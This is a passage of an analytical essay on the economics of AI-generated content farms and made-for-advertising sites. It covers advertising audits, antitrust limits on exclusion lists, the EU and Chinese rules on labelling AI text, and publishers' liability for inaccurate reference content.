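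Exchanges mostly look for made-for-advertising sites, which are built mainly to show advertisements, whatever their content. Ebiquity's *Gaming The Metrics* cites an estimate by the research firm Jounce Media that these sites collect 12.3% of programmatic revenue from web display advertising. An exchange with that mix of sites could lose up to an eighth of its fees by blocking them all. AdExchanger's *MFA Might Finally Be On Its Way Out* reports that Equativ blocked them, first from its private deals and later from all trading, using a list that Jounce updates daily. An exchange that blocks these sites can market itself to advertisers as free of them, and EMARKETER's *The made for advertising problem is here to stay* describes several companies doing so.

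Some of these sites are hard to detect by visiting them. Ebiquity describes research by DeepSee, a firm that classifies websites, on sites that buy their visitors. These sites show a page crowded with advertisements to people who arrive through paid links, and a much cleaner page to anyone who comes directly, which can include the ad exchange's reviewer.

Advertisers have the most to gain but the least information. According to AdExchanger's *The ANA Says Advertisers Are Spending Way Less On MFA*, the average campaign in a 2023 study ran on 44,000 websites. At $10 per site, reviewing each one by hand would cost $440,000. Advertisers therefore rely on lists compiled by an agency or a specialist. An exclusion list names sites to avoid, so a farm can escape it by moving to a new $15 web address. An inclusion list names the only sites allowed, which keeps out new farms but also new honest sites.

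### Audits of advertising spending

The Association of National Advertisers, an American trade group, has audited its members' spending on programmatic advertising since 2023. The first audit covered ordinary websites. Later ones, published as the *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2025) and its 2026 successor, also cover apps and television delivered over the internet.

| Period | Advertisers supplying data | Spending | Share going to made-for-advertising sites |
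|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 study | 21 | $123 million, open web only | 15% |
| April to June 2025 | 21 | $146 million | 0.6% |
| July to September 2025 | 21 | $142 million | 0.5% |
| October to December 2025 | 35 | $142 million | 0.4% |
| January to March 2026 | 66 | $160 million | 1.1% |

The fall from 15% looks dramatic, but the later figures have a different denominator. The auditors start with all spending and deduct losses one after another: fees, fake visits, advertisements that nobody could measure, advertisements that never appeared on screen, and only then made-for-advertising sites. In early 2026 this left 43.3% of the money as useful spending. As a share of the money that had survived the earlier deductions, made-for-advertising sites took

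1.1 / (43.3 + 1.1) ≈ 2.5%

Including connected television in the total also lowers the figure. The web received 42.3% of total spending, so if all the made-for-advertising spending was on the web, its share there was about 6% (2.5% / 0.42). The share did fall for these advertisers, but by much less than the published percentages suggest.

The same method can reverse a comparison. In early 2026, the half of advertisers who got the most useful advertising for their money lost 1.1% of it to made-for-advertising sites, and the other half lost 0.8%. But the less efficient half had already lost far more to unmeasured and unseen advertisements. As a share of what remained after those losses, the more efficient half lost 2.0% and the other half lost 2.4%, so the more efficient advertisers were slightly better at avoiding these sites.

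The rise to 1.1% also doesn't prove that advertisers were shifting spending to farms, because the number of advertisers nearly doubled that quarter. If the original 35 stayed at 0.4% and the 31 newcomers averaged 1.9%, the overall average would be 1.1% without any advertiser changing its behavior. Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), which announced the ANA's next results in August, put useful spending at a record 45.1% but gave no percentage for made-for-advertising sites.

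#### Fewer farms or changed labels

A falling share could mean that there are fewer farms, that these advertisers have stopped buying from them, or that the labels have changed. The labels are unstable. Digiday's *Media buyers weigh the sledgehammer or the scalpel approach to MFA classification* explains that the industry has no agreed definition of a made-for-advertising site. The 2025 audit took its labels from DeepSee alone, so any farm missing from that list counted as a respectable site. Digiday's *Ad tech industry gears up to combat MFAs* reports that when one buyer and one exchange combined their lists, the number of sites they blocked rose by 37%.

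There is little sign that farms have become rarer. EMARKETER cites another series in which made-for-advertising sites took 10% to 13% of open-web programmatic spending in the first three quarters of 2024. DoubleVerify's count of advertising requests from low-quality AI pages more than quadrupled during 2026. DoubleVerify counts space offered for sale, while the ANA measures money spent, so both can be right if farms offer more space and careful advertisers refuse it.

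Changes in ad buying therefore seem the most likely explanation. The audited companies volunteered, and they receive detailed data on where their money goes. Even among them, Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reports that the typical participant spent 0.8% on these sites in the second quarter of 2025, while some spent as much as 28.7%. Farms can also sell their space to the many advertisers outside the audits.

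#### Farms that pass the quality tests

The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG, 2026), an industry body that fights advertising fraud, worked with the ANA and the data company Fiducia on a July 2026 audit that looked specifically for AI slop. Advertisers use this term for low-value content that AI produces in bulk to make money, with little human input. DeepSee classified whole sites across $34 million of spending and put the share of AI slop at 2.4%. A second firm, Mobian, examined individual pages across $15 million of spending, had people check the pages it flagged, and put the share at 1.3%.

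These are shares of programmatic spending on the open web. TAG calls them comparable to the ANA's 1.1%, but it also found that 88% of AI slop counts as made-for-advertising. 88% of 2.4% is 2.1%, nearly twice the ANA's figure for *all* made-for-advertising sites, so the percentages can't be shares of the same total.

The 11,552 sites in the analysis covered recipes, personal finance, parenting and how-to subjects, so of the advertising audits, this one covers the sites most like reference pages. The sites did better than clean sites on the usual measures, with advertisements appearing on screen 77.2% of the time, compared with 74.9%, and fewer fake visits. Advertisers paid $7.08 per thousand advertisements that met the audit's standards, 15% more than on clean sites. A buyer who sets buying software to favor visible advertisements and human visitors may therefore be directing money to such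 sites.

At average rates, a company spending $1 million a year on open-web advertising would recover $13,000 to $24,000 by avoiding AI slop. But the share of spending that went to AI slop ranged from 0.11% to 13.84% across advertisers, or $1,100 to $138,000 on the same budget. Advertisers at the low end have little reason to pay for a better list.

None of these audits checked whether the pages were accurate. TAG found that templated site design was the clearest warning sign, with 30% of AI slop coming from templated sites, compared with 1.2% of clean pages. It found almost no AI slop at well-known publishers, so CNET's explainers would presumably have passed as clean, even though more than half of them needed correcting.

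### What happens when people learn where the advertisements go

Advertisers might try harder to avoid misinformation sites if their customers cared. *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash* (Ahmad et al., *Nature*, 2024) combined data on where advertisements appeared with experiments on consumers and managers. The data covered more than nine million advertisements from 42,000 advertisers. In the main industries, 46% to 80% of brands regularly appeared on misinformation sites, according to NewsGuard's *Stanford researchers find that 67% of advertisers unknowingly place ads on misinformation* (2024).

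In the consumer experiment, people chose between gift cards from different companies. Some then learned that the company they preferred had advertised on misinformation sites, and could choose again. NewsGuard puts the resulting fall in demand at 13%. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in reporting a large fall, but the published abstract also calls the backlash substantial.

The other experiment involved 442 people who had taken executive courses at Stanford or Carnegie Mellon. According to slides from the National Academies, 80% of them believed their company's advertisements did not appear on misinformation sites. Of the companies that the researchers could find in the advertising data, 81% had advertisements on such sites. Managers who had been unsure about their own company showed more interest in a platform-based solution after learning how advertising platforms spread advertisements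 across these sites. Most managers wanted to avoid the sites and didn't know their companies were paying them.

Managers who don't know that their companies advertise on misinformation sites probably don't know when their ads appear on inaccurate explainers either. The same auctions place ads on both glossaries and conspiracy sites. Stanford HAI's *Digital Advertisers Often Fund Misinformation Unwittingly* contrasts these auctions with older media, where ad buyers vetted each newspaper or program first. Managers are probably even less likely to know about ads on a glossary, because journalists and campaigners look for brands next to lies about vaccines rather than confused explanations of compound interest.

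The finding on consumer backlash applies less well to reference sites. Backlash depends on customers hearing about the advertisement and being angry about it. If one customer in a hundred hears about it and demand among those customers falls by 13%, the company loses about 0.13% of its sales. Fewer people would hear about a dull mistake, and most of them wouldn't care. A health guide with a dangerous dose might provoke a reaction like the one in the experiment. Repeating the gift-card test with a brand that advertises on a faulty glossary would settle this fairly cheaply, but nobody seems to have done it.

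### Antitrust limits on exclusion lists

In the United States, competition law now restricts how advertising agencies use such lists. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first imposed limits in September 2025, as a condition of a merger between the agencies Omnicom and IPG. On April 15, 2026, it sued WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. According to the law firm Proskauer, the complaint alleges that the largest agencies had agreed since 2018 on common standards for "brand safety", which means avoiding content that could embarrass an advertiser, instead of competing on their own. A later FTC announcement added Havas, the last of the six big agencies.

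The agencies settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing, according to Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu*. Because they settled, no court has ruled on whether common standards of this kind are illegal.

FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) applies to WPP's American media agency for ten years. WPP may not use its own lists to steer advertising if they are based on political viewpoint, journalistic standards set by a third party, or a commitment to diversity. Political viewpoint includes views on the truth of news reports and of "politically or ideologically contested facts", so WPP can't avoid the rule by calling a site misinformation. Fraudulent content is exempt. An advertiser can still request a list based on any of these grounds, but WPP may not offer that list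 to another client.

An agency can still exclude an ordinary content farm for its cluttered layout, copied template and ten thousand machine-written entries, because these are not political viewpoints. Excluding sites for inaccuracy is riskier. People are unlikely to treat the difference between APR and APY as an ideological dispute, but a farm's guides to vaccines or climate could fall under the order. A cautious agency would therefore exclude sites for how they look and how they produce text, and leave judgments about accuracy to its clients.

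If WPP has to keep each client's list separate, judging accuracy where the facts are contested becomes more expensive. If 100 clients shared one $440,000 review of 44,000 sites, each would pay $4,400. With separate lists, each client would need its own review or have to go directly to a specialist.

The orders also affect NewsGuard, whose ratings are third-party journalistic standards. Its list of AI content farms depends partly on whether a site discloses its use of AI, and an agency's lawyers might consider that criterion a journalistic standard too. MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* reports that the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records in May 2025 but dropped the demand after the April settlements. A judge denied NewsGuard an injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. In October 2026 NewsGuard asked an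 appeals court to stop the FTC from enforcing the Omnicom condition (MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026)).

### Labels for machine-written text

Governments have so far regulated the disclosure of machine-written text more than its accuracy. Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer AI systems to mark their output, including text, so that software can recognize it as artificial. This duty applies from August 2, 2026 for systems that reach the market on or after that day, and from December 2, 2026 for older ones, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

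Readers won't see this mark, but a search engine or an advertising network could look for it instead of relying on an AI detector. How well this works depends on whether the mark survives, since a site owner can have another program reword the text, or use a freely available model and remove the marking step.

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires anyone who uses AI professionally to produce text, and publishes it to inform the public on "matters of public interest", to disclose that a machine wrote it. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me?* explains that this duty kept its original start date of August 2, 2026, and that pages generated before then need no label. The duty probably applies to a guide to vaccination or taxes, but not to a definition of "lrtsjerk".

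The Act requires no label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. Massa, Grech and Scicluna present these conditions as alternatives, but the Act requires both. If either were enough, almost any farm could avoid labelling by naming a company as responsible, though few could show that somebody had read six thousand articles a day. The exception would still have covered CNET's explainers, the clearest documented case of errors surviving human review, because editors had worked on every one and CNET took responsibility for them.

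The labelling rule gives owners some reason to involve a person, but not enough to pay for a proper check. A page with 500 visits earns $2.50, so a $10 check would cost more than the owner could lose even if the label drove away every reader. Thirty seconds of skimming costs 25 cents at the same wage, and would pay for itself if the label drove away a tenth of the readers. Regulators will have to decide whether skimming counts as review, and the decision will fall mostly to national ones, which are mainly responsible for enforcement.

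The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation. For small businesses, the Act applies the lower amount. If a regulator could find its owner, a glossary with $5,000 a year in revenue would face a fine of at most $150.

China's rules are broader and don't depend on whether the subject is of public interest. Since September 1, 2025, the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have required AI services to put visible labels on text that could mislead the public about its origin, and hidden labels in the file's data. People who post such material must declare that it is AI-generated. Platforms must check for the hidden label and add their own notice, or mark the content as suspected AI output if they find only traces of AI. But a user can ask an AI service for text without the visible label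 if the user accepts responsibility for labeling it and the service keeps a record for at least six months.

Both systems treat correct and invented machine-written definitions alike, and neither requires a notice on a false definition that a person wrote. If a label puts readers off correct and invented definitions equally, it makes publishing less profitable without making accuracy more profitable. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's θ, the cost of a false item relative to a true one, would not change. Labels could still help readers who respond by checking important claims elsewhere.

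### Who pays for a wrong answer

In 1988 two people in California went looking for wild mushrooms with *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, a reference book that described which species were safe. They cooked and ate what they found, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, arguing that the book was misleading about some of the deadliest species. A federal appeals court ruled against them in Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991).

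The plaintiffs first argued that the encyclopedia was a defective product, like a car with bad brakes, so the publisher was liable even if it had been careful. The court answered that product liability covers the physical book, not the ideas in it. Earlier courts had held makers of aeronautical charts liable for errors, but the judges considered those charts different from the encyclopedia. They compared a chart to a compass, because both are technical tools that people use directly, and the encyclopedia to a book on how to use a compass.

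The readers' other main argument was negligence, which requires a duty of care. The court held that a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its books are accurate, although it may take one on voluntarily. It also rejected a duty to print a warning. The publisher would have to investigate the contents to know that a particular warning was needed. A general notice that it had not investigated was unnecessary because publishers don't guarantee what they print.

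The judges ruled this way partly to protect free speech. They feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas and theories. A publisher earns a little from each reader but could owe an enormous sum to a single reader, so it might drop all books on medicine, chemistry or wild food, including accurate ones. Courts would also have to decide which statements are false, and when they got a disputed question wrong, they would silence people who were right.

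European product law reaches a similar result without relying on free speech. An Austrian newspaper's health column advised readers to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours when the author had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. In its 2021 Krone judgment, the European Court of Justice held that wrong advice does not make a printed newspaper a defective product. The court left open whether a claim based on fault could succeed under national law.

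#### The case for liability

Putnam bought finished copies of the encyclopedia from a British publisher and neither wrote nor edited it. The owner of a content farm has a role closer to an author's, choosing the topics, instructing the language model and publishing the result. Winter does not settle what duties authors have to their readers. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law, generally protects Google when it links to somebody else's wrong page. An owner who generated the page would find it harder to claim that somebody else had supplied the content.

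The economic argument starts from who can prevent the harm most cheaply. One check by the publisher protects every reader, whereas 500 readers would each have to do their own. American judges sometimes express negligence as a comparison, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A person is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose one foraging guide in twenty contains a dangerous error, one reader in 10,000 is poisoned as a result, and each poisoning does $100,000 of harm. For a page with 500 readers, the expected harm is

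0.05 × 500 × (1 / 10,000) × $100,000 = $250

A $10 human check costs far less than the $250 in harm from a mistake, but the owner won't pay for it out of $2.50 in advertising revenue. Liability would make the owner bear the $250. It would also concentrate checking where mistakes hurt people, because an invented meaning for a word nobody uses harms hardly anyone. Ranking and advertising prices don't depend on how much harm a mistake does. The experiment with AI agents in credence-goods markets also supports liability, since nothing else solved the problem in one-off dealings.

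The same figures illustrate the judges' concern in Winter. Suppose the human check catches 90% of the dangerous errors, leaving an expected harm of $25. Under liability without fault, the owner faces $35 in costs and will not publish. If the guide is worth 10 cents to each of its 500 readers, they lose $50 in value. Liability for negligence is milder, because an owner who has taken reasonable care owes nothing for the remaining errors. Even then, the page's revenue would cover only an automated check, so the outcome would depend on whether courts accepted that as reasonable care.

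Small errors would mostly go unpunished under either rule. A saver who confuses APR with APY may lose $12 a year, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer. The reader would also have to notice the mistake, remember which page it came from and prove that it caused the loss, and readers of credence goods usually don't notice the mistake.

Liability is harder to enforce against owners who can't pay damages. People Inc. has assets that an injured reader could claim. The owner of a $15 web address, who may live abroad and publish under an invented name, has almost none and can abandon the site if someone threatens to sue. If only established publishers had to fear lawsuits, liability would raise their costs but not the farms'.
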